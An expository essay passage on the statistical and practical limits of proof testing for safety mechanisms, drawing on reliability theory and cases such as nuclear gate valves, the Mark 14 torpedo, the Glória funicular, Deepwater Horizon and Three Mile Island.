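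The worst prior also depends on which measure of safety is being assessed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, warns against using the worst prior for one measure to assess another. The resulting errors always make the system look safer than the evidence justifies.

### When repeated passes are not separate evidence

All these calculations count each pass as new evidence. But repeating a test case adds no evidence if the program is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input and starting state.

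One remedy is to vary the test cases. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), a report for the European Space Agency, defines statistical testing as testing with randomly generated cases that have the same probabilities as in actual use. Each case is then an independent sample of the demands that occur in use, so n passes can count as n trials.

Repeating the same test on a valve adds information because the valve ages between tests, but two tests on the same morning would reveal little more about corrosion than one.

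Salako and Zhao study the cases between independent tests and tests that all have the same outcome. Their model has two parameters, the probability of failure on demand (PFD), p, and the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If a failure is no more likely after a failure than at any other time, the tests are independent and the chance of n passes is (1 − p)^n. If a failure always follows a failure, every test has the same outcome and the chance of n passes is 1 − p, however large n is. A mechanism with a PFD of 0.001 would then have a 99.9 percent chance of passing a million tests.

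They next consider an assessor who thinks the tests are probably independent but allows a 5 percent chance that their outcomes tend to repeat. As passes accumulate, the assessor's minimum confidence in a PFD of 1 in 10,000 rises to a peak and then falls towards zero.

A long run of passes without a failure can reduce confidence in a mechanism, as a simpler example shows. Suppose there is a 95 percent probability that a mechanism has a PFD of 1 in 10,000 and a sound test rig, and a 5 percent probability that it is much worse and the rig reports a pass whatever happens. After 1,000 passes, the probability of the good case has hardly changed. After 50,000 passes, it is only 11 percent, because even the good mechanism would probably have failed a few times by then.

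The fall towards zero is a worst case, and it depends on the prior. In preliminary results from Salako and Zhao, doubt about independence matters much less when the assessor allows some chance that the software has no faults. Staff can also easily reduce the danger by varying the test cases and occasionally testing a mechanism they know is faulty, to confirm that the rig can report a failure.

### Pooling similar units

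An operator that tests 50 similar valves once a year can collect 300 passes in six years, which is enough to support a claim of 1 in 100. A single valve would need about 300 years. Failure rates for valves therefore come from databases that cover many sites, and a claim of level 2 for one valve depends far more on the records of other valves than on its own.

Pooling the records assumes that every valve has the same PFD. Suppose that 49 of the 50 valves have a PFD of 0.1 percent, but the last, in a corrosive atmosphere, has a PFD of 10 percent. The group still has a 40 percent chance of passing all 300 tests. The resulting limit of 1 percent is correct for the average PFD, which is 0.3 percent, but the bad valve's PFD is ten times that limit. Pooling also assumes that the tests are independent, which they are not if one bad batch of seals affects many valves.

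Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, also ask whether a new product belongs to the group. Engineers can compare the materials, dimensions and service conditions of two valves, but Littlewood and Strigini write that there is no convincing measure of similarity between two programs, and that even programs from the same team may differ in some way that matters.

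They also calculate how little a developer's good record proves, even if we accept the similarity. If all n products made with a method have succeeded, and there is no other reason to trust the method, the probability that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a one in 12 chance of missing its target.

Identical copies of one program certainly belong to the same group, because they contain the same faults. But running 50 copies on the same input amounts to a single test, so pooling their results helps only if their users give them different inputs.

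### Testing for very high reliability

The most critical systems require a very large number of passes. Civil aviation authorities ask for less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini consider this reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They question whether anyone could know before the aircraft entered service that the software met this requirement.

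If an observer has no prior reason to favour a low failure rate, and a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). The program therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again. To have an even chance of another billion hours without failure, the observer would need to have seen a billion already.

Stronger prior beliefs reduce the testing needed, but the conclusion then rests mostly on those beliefs. In one example, a program survives 1,000 hours of running, and the observer wants to conclude that it has an even chance of surviving a further million. Before the test begins, one prior that leads to this conclusion already gives the program a 46 percent chance of surviving a million hours.

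Butler and Finelli of NASA reach a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They consider a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If one copy were tested continuously, it would take an average of 1.14 million years to fail. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

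Repairing the faults that tests reveal does not remove the need for extensive testing, because the frequent faults appear first and the rare ones remain. In data that Littlewood and Strigini give for a command and control system, the estimated average time between failures rose less than fourfold from the 40th failure to the 130th, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Butler and Finelli extrapolate from the early faults in another program to estimate that finding its 23rd fault alone would take 340,000 years.

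Littlewood and Wright, cited by Salako and Muhammad, found that after a fault is fixed, it is more conservative to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair achieved nothing than to restart the count from zero passes.

Mechanisms that seldom have to act are easier to test. Butler and Finelli's aircraft system processes ten inputs a second. They calculate that testing a system with the same target but only one input a month would take 16 days, if each test takes a tenth of a second. They set this case aside because such systems are not usually real-time, but it is close to the case of software in an emergency shutdown system. At one simulated demand per second, the 29,956 passes needed to support a PFD of 1 in 10,000 would take little more than eight hours.

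In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheap computing has made much longer simulated test runs feasible, but point out that doubts about the test equipment, and about the program that decides whether each answer is right, now limit how strong a claim the passes can support. The proposed British version of the EPR nuclear reactor needs a protection system with a PFD of one in a billion, which would take about three billion passes. A hundred computers, each running ten tests a second, could finish them in about five weeks. But even a one in 1,000 chance that the checking program accepted wrong answers would reduce confidence in the system by far more than the last billion passes could raise it.

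### Evidence from fleets, design and proof

Operating records show that some products have extremely reliable designs. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year. A fleet accumulates such evidence much faster than a laboratory, but only after people have begun to depend on the product. Even a fleet can take too long. At the rate of use implied by their aircraft example, 1,000 aircraft would need about 900 years without a failure to support a claim of one failure per billion hours with 95 percent confidence.

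Another approach is to design the plant so that no single program has to be so reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that forbid assuming a PFD better than 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software. According to Salako and Zhao, the Sizewell B nuclear plant had a target of 1 in 1,000 for its software-based protection system and 1 in 10,000 for a separate hardwired one. Multiplying these gives the 1 in 10 million that the plant needed, but this is valid only if the two systems fail independently.

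Designers can also try to make the software simple enough to verify by reasoning. The paper *Design for Validation* proposes systems whose reliability does not depend directly on quantities that nobody can measure accurately. A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification covers every input, including those too rare to appear in any test. Littlewood and Strigini mainly object that a proof concerns a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that this description may not match the real world. The proof may also contain an error, in which case it gives no indication of how bad the program might be.

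Certifiers at the time avoided this calculation. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the aviation guidelines set a very low failure probability, acknowledged that nobody could demonstrate it for software, and required evidence of good development practice instead. Similarly, *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that one part of the general safety standard, IEC 61508, highly recommends statistical testing for software at level 4, but another part recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

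By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found that both sides of the argument were using their work. Some engineers cited it to defend certifying systems without failure probabilities, arguing that these could not be obtained. Others rejected any use of probabilities for design faults and wanted better development practices. Littlewood and Strigini replied that nobody can settle which practices are good enough without estimating how often the resulting systems fail. They also denied having set a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 on what testing can show, although later writers often assumed they had. The limit depends on the system, the budget and the other evidence.

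Littlewood and Strigini would now give more weight to the possibility that software is free of faults, which proofs and careful development directly support. If software has an even chance of being fault-free before testing, 10,000 passes reduce the chance of failure on the next demand to at most 1 in 36,000. An assessor would first have to justify the even chance. That requires records of how often software that seemed fault-free later turned out to have faults, and how often proved properties turned out to be false. Littlewood and Strigini complain that the industry does not collect these records.

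## Whether the test conditions match the emergency

A test can exercise every part of a mechanism and still be much easier than an emergency. The pressure may be lower, the fluid cooler, the run shorter or the load better centred. This is a different problem from low test coverage. At Browns Ferry, the test missed a part because the timed strokes moved the stem but not the disc. In most of the cases below, the part moves and passes the test but is too weak for the load in an emergency, even if it has developed no fault since the test.

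### Demands unlike the test

The limits in the previous section treat each test as a random sample of the demands that the mechanism will face. Suppose instead that a share u of real demands differs from the test in some way that affects the outcome. Let p be the probability of failure on demands that resemble the test, and q the probability of failure on the others. Then

PFD = (1 − u)p + uq

Passes limit p but not q, which could be anything from 0 to 1. After 120 passes in a row, p is at most about 2.5 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If 5 percent of demands are unlike the test, the only limit that this record supports assumes that the mechanism fails every one of them:

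0.95 × 0.0247 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.073

That is about three times the limit from the passes alone.

| Share of demands unlike the test | Limit on PFD after 120 passes | Limit on PFD after 2,995 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 20% | 22% | 20% |

More tests of the same kind soon stop lowering the limit. If u is 5 percent, the limit never falls below 5 percent, so test results alone cannot support a claim better than integrity level 1. A level 2 claim requires u to be below 1 percent, and the tests give no information about u.

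Five passes under the harder conditions limit q to about 45 percent, which lowers the overall limit to 4.6 percent, further than any number of ordinary passes could. This overall limit combines two limits that each hold with 95 percent confidence, so it holds with only about 90 percent confidence.

Engineers often have good reason to think q is well below 1, but they have to justify this with something other than the passed tests. If they can justify a q of 10 percent from the design, the overall limit is 2.8 percent.

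The formula also weights every demand equally, although the unusual ones may be the most dangerous. A shutdown valve might close 19 times because of false alarms, with little flow in the line, and once because a pipe has burst. Then u is only 5 percent, but nearly all the potential harm comes from the burst. The same arithmetic applies to a learned safety filter when distribution shift changes the messages it receives.

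### Nuclear valves tested without flow

Many safety valves in nuclear plants are gate valves, in which a motor pushes a disc across the pipe. When water or steam is flowing, the pressure difference presses the disc against its guides and seat, and the motor has to overcome the friction. The standard calculation adds three forces:

thrust to close = disc factor × disc area × pressure difference + force of the fluid on the stem + friction in the stem's seal

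The disc factor is in effect a coefficient of friction, and the industry typically used 0.3. For a disc of 25 square inches and a pressure difference of 1,000 pounds per square inch (psi), the first term is 7,500 pounds, the weight of about 3.4 tonnes. If nothing is flowing and the pressure is equal on both sides, the term is zero. A test without flow therefore omits what is usually the largest load.

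American nuclear plants routinely tested safety-related motor-operated valves by timing each stroke, "usually without fluid pressure or flow in the lines", according to the NRC's *Safety-Related Motor-Operated Valve Testing and Surveillance* (1989).

The NRC's *Motor-Operated Valve Common Mode Failures During Plant Transients* (1985) describes a 1981 event at San Onofre Unit 1 in California, in which valves in both redundant trains of the safety injection system failed to open against a real pressure difference. Staff had tested the valves at every refuelling outage, but the rules did not require a pressure difference in the test. The failure did no harm because no accident had occurred and the reactor did not need the water.

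The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio lost all feedwater to its steam generators on 9 June 1985. Two valves in the backup supply had closed by mistake, and their motors could not reopen them, so staff opened them by hand. Each motor had a torque switch, which stops the motor if it has to turn too hard, and a bypass that disables this switch as the valve starts to open. On both valves the bypass ended too early, so the torque switch stopped the motor before the disc was off its seat. When the plant's owner later reproduced the failure, the valves opened at a low pressure difference but not at a high one, so they would have passed any test done without pressure.

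The NRC asked plants to correct the switch settings on certain valves and, where practicable, to test those valves at the greatest pressure difference they might face. Earlier warnings had indicated that the switches were not the only problem. The NRC's *Failure of Gate Type Valves to Close Against Differential Pressure* (1981) had reported that, in tests by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), some gate valves failed to close fully in steam at about 2,400 psi, close to their intended service conditions.

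The NRC then paid the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory to close valves against a blowdown, the violent flow from a broken pipe. DeWall and Steele's *BWR Reactor Water Cleanup System Flexible Wedge Gate Isolation Valve Qualification* reports the first phase, which took place in 1988. They fitted force sensors to the stems of two 6-inch valves and ran 14 tests in which the valves had to cut off the flow. The standard equation predicted the thrust correctly only when the valves opened at room temperature with no flow. In hot water the valves needed much more force than their manufacturers had predicted, and one needed a third more thrust to close than calculated.

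The preliminary results, together with data that plants had collected since 1985, led the NRC to send Generic Letter 89-10 to every American nuclear plant on 28 June 1989. The NRC wrote that the stroke-time test was useful but not enough to show that a valve would work under the conditions the plant was designed for. It asked each plant to work out the greatest pressure difference and flow for every safety-related motor-operated valve, set the switches accordingly, and test the valve under those conditions where practicable. Plants had five years or three refuelling outages, whichever was longer. The NRC did not ask them to simulate a pipe break in the line containing the valve, so even the improved tests left out the most severe condition.

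The second phase, in Germany in 1989, used three 6-inch and three 10-inch valves. An information notice from the NRC (1990) gives the thrust that each needed during a blowdown. Three valves of the same nominal size, in water at the same temperature and similar pressures, differed greatly:

| 6-inch valve | Pressure difference | Water temperature | Thrust needed to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walworth | 920 psi | 520°F | 9,000 lb |
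| Velan | 950 psi | 520°F | 14,000 lb |
| Anchor/Darling | 900 psi | 520°F | more than 23,000 lb |

The notice lists 18 blowdown tests from the two phases. The equation predicted too little thrust in all 18 with a disc factor of 0.3, and in ten with a factor of 0.5. The laboratory had tried to choose motors strong enough to close every valve regardless of the prediction, but the Anchor/Darling valve in the table still stopped before it was fully shut.

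Blowdowns also caused considerable internal damage to at least four valves that had worked normally in gentler flow. Closing a valve from a partly open position did not reveal the problem, because in some tests the damage began before the valve was half closed. A valve could therefore pass a low-flow or partial-stroke test and still be damaged when it closes in an emergency.

These results do not show how many installed valves would have failed. A supplement to the generic letter (NRC, 1990) concluded only that deficiencies "might exist" in certain valves at boiling-water reactors. The NRC asked those plants to correct any deficiencies they found, either within 18 months or by the end of the next refuelling outage, whichever was later.

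### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 was the US Navy's main submarine torpedo at the start of the Second World War. Like a safety mechanism, a torpedo sits unused for a long time and then has to work once, so the Navy had a similar problem judging from tests whether it would work. Each torpedo cost about $10,000, according to the Naval Submarine League, roughly the price of a fighter aircraft without its engine. The Navy designed its tests to avoid damaging torpedoes and target ships.

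Cox (2017) writes in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*, a history published by the Navy, that the Navy never tested a production torpedo against an actual target before the war. It used practice heads with an upward-looking camera in place of the magnetic sensor meant to set off the explosive beneath a ship. If the torpedo passed under the ship, the test counted as a success. These tests had low coverage because they left out the detonation. They also differed from combat in ways that affected the parts they did test.

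Torpedoes with live warheads ran too deep. The Navy's torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island, believed the error was four feet and blamed the practice heads, which were lighter than warheads. In June 1942 submariners in Australia fired torpedoes through fishing nets and measured an error of about 11 feet. Cox reports that by then Pacific Fleet submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes with very little success. The Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for torpedoes, criticised the submariners' method but agreed in August that the error was ten feet.

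The Naval Undersea Museum attributes the deep running to the heavier warheads. The Naval Submarine League adds a second cause, which the station's test could not detect. The torpedo's depth gear relied on water pressure at a port near the tail. Water rushing past the hull lowered the pressure there, so the gear steered the torpedo too deep. The recorder that Newport used to check the depth sat in the test head, where the flow lowered the pressure by almost the same amount, so the two instruments agreed even though both were wrong. The recorder gave correct readings when checked in still water, because the error appeared only when the torpedo was moving. Heavier practice heads would have made the test more realistic but would not have removed this error.

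The exploder that was supposed to fire when the torpedo struck a ship had worked well at 33.5 knots. The Mark 14 travelled at 46.3 knots, and the forces in a square hit rise with the square of the speed:

(46.3 / 33.5)² ≈ 1.9

The force of a direct hit bent the pins that guided the firing mechanism, so some torpedoes struck their targets without exploding. Glancing hits produced less force and set off the torpedo more often, so well-aimed shots were more likely to fail. The Navy confirmed the fault by firing torpedoes at a cliff in Hawaii.

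The magnetic sensor had a similar weakness. It worked best where the Earth's magnetic field is steep, as at Newport, where the field dips at about 60 degrees. The field is closer to horizontal nearer the magnetic equator, so a sensor that worked at Newport might not work there at all.

*Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011) reports that the Navy took 21 months after the attack on Pearl Harbor to find and fix all three problems, because they masked one another. While torpedoes ran too deep, for example, few struck a ship, so crews had little chance to learn that the contact exploder was faulty. Each repair slightly changed the conditions of use and exposed the next defect.

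### The Glória funicular

Engineers had at least tried to imitate real use in the torpedo tests. The only evidence that the emergency brakes on Lisbon's Glória funicular would work seems to have come from ordinary service. The funicular's two cars ran on a steep street, joined by a cable so that each balanced the other. On 3 September 2025 the cable broke, and the upper car ran down the hill, derailed and hit a building. At least 16 people died, according to DW.

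GPIAAF, the Portuguese office that investigates rail accidents, published its first findings within days of the Lisbon funicular crash. CTV News reports that the driver had applied the brakes, but that they could not stop the car without the counterweight system. A preliminary report in October found that the emergency brake system had not worked properly and that nobody had ever tested it, according to the BBC's *Lisbon funicular crash initial report reveals litany of failings*.

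The investigators thus describe a missing test rather than a misleading one. Normal running could still have been misleading, because drivers braked with the cable attached. Suppose, with invented figures, that the upper car weighs 15 tonnes with its passengers and the lower one 13. While the cable holds, the brakes need to resist only the pull from the two-tonne difference. Once it breaks, the upper car's brakes must resist the pull of all 15 tonnes. If the brakes are meant to stop a car after the cable breaks, every relevant demand is unlike ordinary service, so u in the mixture formula is 100 percent and even a million normal stops would place no limit on the PFD.

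Other checks could not make up for the missing test. According to DW, the cable did not meet the specifications in force. The Portugal News (2025) quotes GPIAAF's finding that the place where it broke "was not visible during any of these inspections". Lusa (2025) reported that the inspections due on the day of the accident were recorded as complete, but investigators had evidence that nobody carried them out at the recorded time. GPIAAF recommended that the operator, Carris, keep Lisbon's funiculars closed until a specialised body had reassessed them.

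All of this is provisional. According to the BBC, the preliminary report described its information as "incomplete" and warned against presuming anyone's guilt. A separate inquiry by prosecutors was still open shortly before the first anniversary of the derailment, according to the Ministério Público's *Descarrilamento do elevador da Glória*.

### The Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and exploded, killing 11 workers. A blowout preventer, a stack of large valves for closing the well, stood on the seabed below. Its last resort was the blind shear ram, a pair of blades designed to cut through the drill pipe and seal the hole. If the preventer lost contact with the rig, either of two control pods could trigger the ram with power from its own batteries.

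In its 2014 report on the preventer, the US Chemical Safety Board described hidden failures in both pods. A wiring error in the blue pod had drained a battery and disabled the pod. The yellow pod also had a wiring error and a flat battery, but the two faults happened to cancel each other out, and the Board concluded that this pod probably did trigger the ram. In routine tests the pods drew their power from the rig, so a successful test did not show that the batteries would work.

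The ram then closed on a buckled pipe. Part of the pipe lay off centre, where the blades could not cut it cleanly, and the well kept flowing. The Board attributed the buckling to the large difference between the pressures inside and outside the pipe, which can bend a pipe even under tension. Det Norske Veritas, which examined the recovered preventer for the US government in 2011, also blamed a buckled pipe, but thought the flow had pushed the pipe upwards and bent it.

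On either account, the blowout itself created the condition that caused the ram to fail. A shear test on land normally uses a straight pipe centered in the opening, with nothing flowing past it. A buckled pipe is different from unusually cold weather, which might happen to coincide with one emergency in 20. If uncontrolled flow tends to buckle the pipe, u could be large among the emergencies that matter most, even though crews would never see a buckled pipe in a drill.

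### Judging similarity

The sociologist Trevor Pinch argued in *Testing—One, Two, Three… Testing!* (1993) that anyone who uses a test to predict performance has to assume that the test is similar to real use in every way that matters. The test result cannot show that this assumption is true. A second test might compare the two, but then someone has to judge whether the second test is similar enough to real use.

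Donald MacKenzie studied a dispute of this kind in *From Kwajalein to Armageddon?* (1989). The United States tested its long-range missiles by firing them from California towards Kwajalein, an atoll in the Pacific. In a war, the missiles would have flown north over the Arctic. Critics doubted that accuracy on one route showed accuracy on the other, partly because the Earth's gravity varies from place to place. Defenders answered that they understood these variations well enough to correct for them. Both sides accepted the test results but disagreed about whether the two flights were alike.

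In *When the Chick Hits the Fan* (2007), John Downer applies the argument to aircraft engines. Before an engine enters service, engineers fire dead birds into it from a compressed-air gun while it runs. They have to decide how heavy the birds should be, how many to fire, how fast, and at which part of the fan, and whether a bird from a freezer behaves like a live one. Downer points out that realism conflicts with repeatability, because a test that varied as much as real flocks do would make it hard to compare two engines or repeat a result. The standard test is therefore simpler than a real bird strike, and engineers have to judge which simplifications are harmless.

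An accident in January 2009 showed how much can depend on whether test conditions match the emergency. US Airways Flight 1549 struck a flock of Canada geese after leaving New York, lost nearly all thrust in both engines and landed on the Hudson River. The National Transportation Safety Board found that each engine had taken in at least two geese weighing about eight pounds each. Both engines had met their standard, but its large-bird test used a single four-pound bird and allowed the engine to stop running as long as it did not endanger the aircraft.

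Regulators make similar judgements about valves. After EPRI tested valves in steam in 1980, the NRC objected that the tests did not include the types of valve and actuator installed at Fort Calhoun, a plant in Nebraska. The owner agreed to test a valve identical in "form, fit and function", and the NRC accepted this. The three 6-inch valves in the German tests differed greatly from one another, which suggests that the objection was reasonable.

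But the general argument is not enough to cast doubt on a particular test. No two events are alike in every respect, so the same doubt applies to any prediction from experience, including very reliable ones. A critic needs to identify a difference and give some reason to think it matters. Pinch, MacKenzie and Downer do show that the number of passes cannot settle whether a difference matters, and that anyone who relies on the passes should be able to explain why the difference is harmless.

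### When engineers can extrapolate

Engineers can often give such an explanation. If friction rises in proportion to the pressure difference, they can measure it at two moderate pressures and calculate it for a higher one. They can then allow for errors by fitting a motor with more thrust than the calculation requires. They can sometimes make the test harsher than any emergency. For example, inspectors fill a pressure vessel with water and raise the pressure well above the vessel's working limit. If every real demand is no harder than the test, q is no greater than the probability of failing the test, and the 2.5 percent limit applies again whatever the value of u.

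This approach had some success with the nuclear valves. EPRI used tests in flow loops and working plants to develop a method of predicting the thrust a valve needs. According to the NRC's *Motor-Operated Valve Performance Issues* (1996), the NRC accepted the method in March 1996, with conditions, for plants that could not test a valve under full load. The research also showed why simple extrapolation can go wrong. The friction coefficient of the hard alloy on the valve seats fell as the pressure difference rose, which made the valves easier to move than a low-pressure test would suggest. But motion under load could reduce the motor's thrust by up to 30 percent, so a motor that produced 20,000 pounds in a test without flow might produce only 14,000 in an emergency.

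Extrapolating from test conditions to real ones fails if something new happens in between. In the first Idaho tests, the thrust for both valves closely followed the standard equation when there was no flow. Against a full blowdown, one valve still behaved roughly linearly, and a disc factor of 0.5 was just enough to cover it. The other did not, because the metal guides that held its disc deformed and tore. It behaved more regularly when the water was further below its boiling point, a condition for which the equation had no term. DeWall and Steele concluded that the available methods could not detect the small design differences that caused such large differences in response. From the no-flow results alone, an engineer would have had no reason to trust one valve more than the other.

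The same doubt remained after plants improved their tests. Almost all the flow tests they ran in response to Generic Letter 89-10 used pumped water. Several gate valves that EPRI tested in blowdowns behaved unpredictably and suffered internal damage, and the NRC warned that extrapolating from pumped flow to a blowdown might not be enough.

Sometimes the physics is well known but nobody applies it. A short calculation would have shown that the Mark 14 torpedo's exploder faced almost twice the force that exploders in its slower predecessors did. The theory behind the depth error was also available in the 1930s, although the Naval Submarine League thinks most design engineers probably did not know it. Newport had a monopoly on torpedo development and worked in great secrecy, so few outsiders could point out the mistake.

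It can also be hard to tell whether test or emergency conditions are harsher. A plant may raise a valve's torque setting so that the motor can close the valve against full flow. The NRC cautioned that the valve may then be subjected to greater forces when it closes with no flow. A test without flow would be easier for the motor but harder on some of the valve's parts, so neither a test with full flow nor one without flow could replace the other.

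The Navy made a mistake of this kind with the Mark 13, a torpedo that aircraft dropped into the sea. Because the impact often broke the torpedo's components, the Navy told pilots to fly low and slow, which left them more exposed to enemy fighters. Tests after the Battle of Midway in 1942 showed that the angle at which the torpedo hit the water mattered more than its speed or the height of the drop. According to Cox, the low, slow approach made the torpedo hit the water at a very flat angle, which damaged it more.

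## How testing can change the mechanism or its behaviour

Even a test that closely imitates an emergency can mislead if it changes the mechanism. Preparation for a test can remove a fault before anyone records it. The test can also wear the mechanism out or leave it disabled. Some machines behave differently when they detect a test.

### Preconditioning and as-found tests

Preconditioning, such as lubricating a valve just before its test, may well free a stuck valve, so the plant is no less safe right after the test. But it also hides the fact that the valve was stuck, possibly for half a year.

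This loss of information distorts later calculations. Suppose that a group of valves develops 20 hidden failures per million hours, and that work before the yearly test fixes nine out of ten of them before staff can record them. Staff will then record only two failures per million hours. An engineer using that rate will calculate an average PFD of 0.009 (integrity level 2), when the true figure is about 0.08 (level 1).

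The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, addressed the practice in an information notice, *Preconditioning of plant structures, systems, and components before ASME code inservice testing* (1997), and in guidance for inspectors, *Preconditioning of Structures, Systems, and Components Before Determining Operability* (1998). It expects plants to test equipment "as found", meaning before anyone has cleaned, lubricated, exercised or adjusted it.

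As an exception, the guidance allows staff to prepare equipment before a test to protect people or the equipment, or to follow the manufacturer's recommendations, if the benefit outweighs the value of an as-found result. Staff should evaluate and document this preconditioning beforehand. Preconditioning is unacceptable if it makes the equipment pass by altering its performance.

NRC inspectors reported some straightforward violations. One plant lubricated the stems of four containment spray valves before timing the valves. Another told technicians to inspect, clean and lubricate circuit breakers before a test that was meant to check them in the condition they were found.

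Other cases were easier to miss. At one plant, a single hand switch opened two valves, A and B. Staff turned the switch and timed valve A, closed both valves, then turned the switch again and timed valve B. Valve B had therefore always moved once shortly before its own test. If it tended to stick, the first stroke could have freed it. Two people with stopwatches could have timed both valves on the first stroke.

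A test can still be representative when the mechanism is routinely maintained. The NRC accepts the practice of venting gas from a pump every week and testing the pump at various times during the week. An emergency could also come at any time in the week, so the tests cover the conditions the pump might be in when one occurs. If staff vented the pump only just before each monthly test, it would be free of gas at every test, but gas would have built up again by the time of most emergencies.

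Inspectors have to ask whether the equipment would have failed without the preparation, but often nobody can tell because the preparation has destroyed the evidence. Gas and water are easier to assess than a sticky stem because staff can measure how much they remove and work out whether the equipment would have run with it inside. The guidance requires such an evaluation when staff vent a pump directly before a test.

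As-found testing may require two tests, because maintenance after the first can make a second necessary to show that the equipment still works. The NRC notes that some plants shortened their outages by doing the maintenance first, so that one test could serve both purposes. A test done after maintenance gives a baseline for later comparisons but doesn't show that the equipment would have worked in the months before the maintenance.

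### Cold starts of diesel generators

Testing some equipment without preparation damages it. American nuclear plants used to test their emergency diesel generators every month with a fast start. According to *Results of Diesel Generator Aging Study* (Beckjord, 1989), an engine had to reach full speed and voltage in 10 to 12 seconds and full load in 30 to 45 seconds. The regulator based these times on the sudden loss of cooling water through a large broken pipe. In a fast cold start, staff do not warm or lubricate the engine first.

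There was good reason for these tests. The NRC's *Item B-56* puts the generators' average starting reliability at about 94 percent in the 1970s, when the regulator took up the issue, against a goal of 99 percent for new plants. But engineers in the industry came to suspect that the tests were wearing out the engines. In *Fast Cold Starts of Diesel Generators* (1983), a letter to all operating reactors, the NRC asked how many fast cold starts each generator had made in the past year, and how many of them were for tests, maintenance and real demands.

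Seven months later, the NRC's *Proposed Staff Actions to Improve and Maintain Diesel Generator Reliability* (1984), also known as Generic Letter 84-15, stated that fast cold starts cause premature degradation and asked plants to describe how they would reduce the number of these starts. Beckjord explains that plants then needed only one fast start from ambient temperature every 184 days. In the other months they could warm and lubricate the engine first, which cut the number of cold starts from about 12 a year to two.

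Beckjord's paper summarises Pacific Northwest Laboratory research on 1,984 generator failures from 1965 to 1984. Vibration, thermal shock and extreme loads together accounted for 27 percent of failures, the largest share of any group of causes. Fast starts contribute to these stresses, but so does ordinary running, so the figure does not show how many failures tests caused. The laboratory's experts recommended bringing the engine up to speed over about 30 seconds and then adding load over 5 to 30 minutes. They concluded that this would adequately test every component except possibly the relays that connect the electrical loads in sequence.

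A slow start cannot directly show that an engine will reach full speed in ten seconds. In 1989, NRC staff and an industry group still disagreed about whether plants needed a fast-start test every six months to match the accident assumed in their design. According to an NRC summary, the guide eventually issued in 1993 eliminated cold fast starts. Standard specifications from 1992 required a ten-second start every 184 days, but from the engine's normal standby condition.

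The older rules also required more frequent tests of a generator that had failed several times. This helped staff detect a decline sooner, but it caused the most wear in engines that were already unreliable. The 1993 guide reduced this accelerated testing, and in 1994 Grimes forwarded a proposal to remove it from plants' technical specifications altogether (*Forwarding of Proposed NRC Generic Letter Regarding Removal of Accelerated Testing*).

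Beckjord recommends getting more information from each start instead. When staff only count passes and failures, a fall in reliability from 98 to 92 percent can take a year or more to show, and even sensitive criteria have only a 60 percent chance of detecting it. Staff could take about 50 measurements three times during each monthly run and look for signs of wear before the engine fails. This requires instruments, which most plants already had, and people who can interpret the readings.

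By the early 1990s the industry's generators were about 98 percent reliable. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from gentler tests, because plants had also corrected many of the faults that stopped engines from starting. Part of the rise may also only reflect tests that were easier to pass, since a warm, lubricated engine starts more easily than a cold one.

Maintenance carried a similar risk. Engines in the laboratory's data failed more often after routine overhauls, so Beckjord recommends overhauling an engine only when its condition requires it. Like the Browns Ferry case, this finding is evidence against the assumption that an overhaul makes equipment as good as new.

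### Three Mile Island and restoration errors

To test a mechanism, staff often have to close a valve, disconnect a wire or switch off an automatic signal. If they forget to reverse this, the mechanism may pass the test and then be useless until somebody notices.

On 28 March 1979, the main feedwater pumps stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The emergency pumps started, and an operator saw within 14 seconds that they were running. But a valve was closed in each of the two lines to the steam generators, which remove heat from the reactor, so no water could get through. A light in the control room indicated each closed valve. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. The crew found and opened the valves after eight minutes.

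Staff had tested the emergency feedwater system two days earlier, and the procedure required them to close both valves and then reopen them. The president's commission on the accident, led by John Kemeny, could not establish that the test left the valves closed, though many people have blamed it. There was no automatic record of the valves' positions to settle the question. The commission considered three explanations likely: staff never reopened the valves after the test, someone later closed them by mistake from outside the control room, or the operators closed them by mistake in the first moments of the accident.

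The commission concluded that the eight minutes without emergency feedwater, caused by the closed valves, had no significant effect on the outcome, though they added to the operators' confusion. A relief valve that stuck open and the operators' decision to cut back the emergency cooling water contributed more to the reactor damage. The case still shows that a plant can run with its emergency feedwater blocked, in breach of its licence, while two lights indicate the fault.

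Restoration errors raise the average PFD by the same amount however often the mechanism is tested. If each test has a probability r of leaving the mechanism disabled until the next test, the mechanism is disabled for a fraction r of the intervals between tests, which adds r to its average PFD. More frequent tests shorten each outage but cause more of them. If staff forget to restore the pipeline valve after one test in 100, its PFD with yearly tests rises from 0.0088 to about 0.019, and the valve drops from level 2 to level 1.

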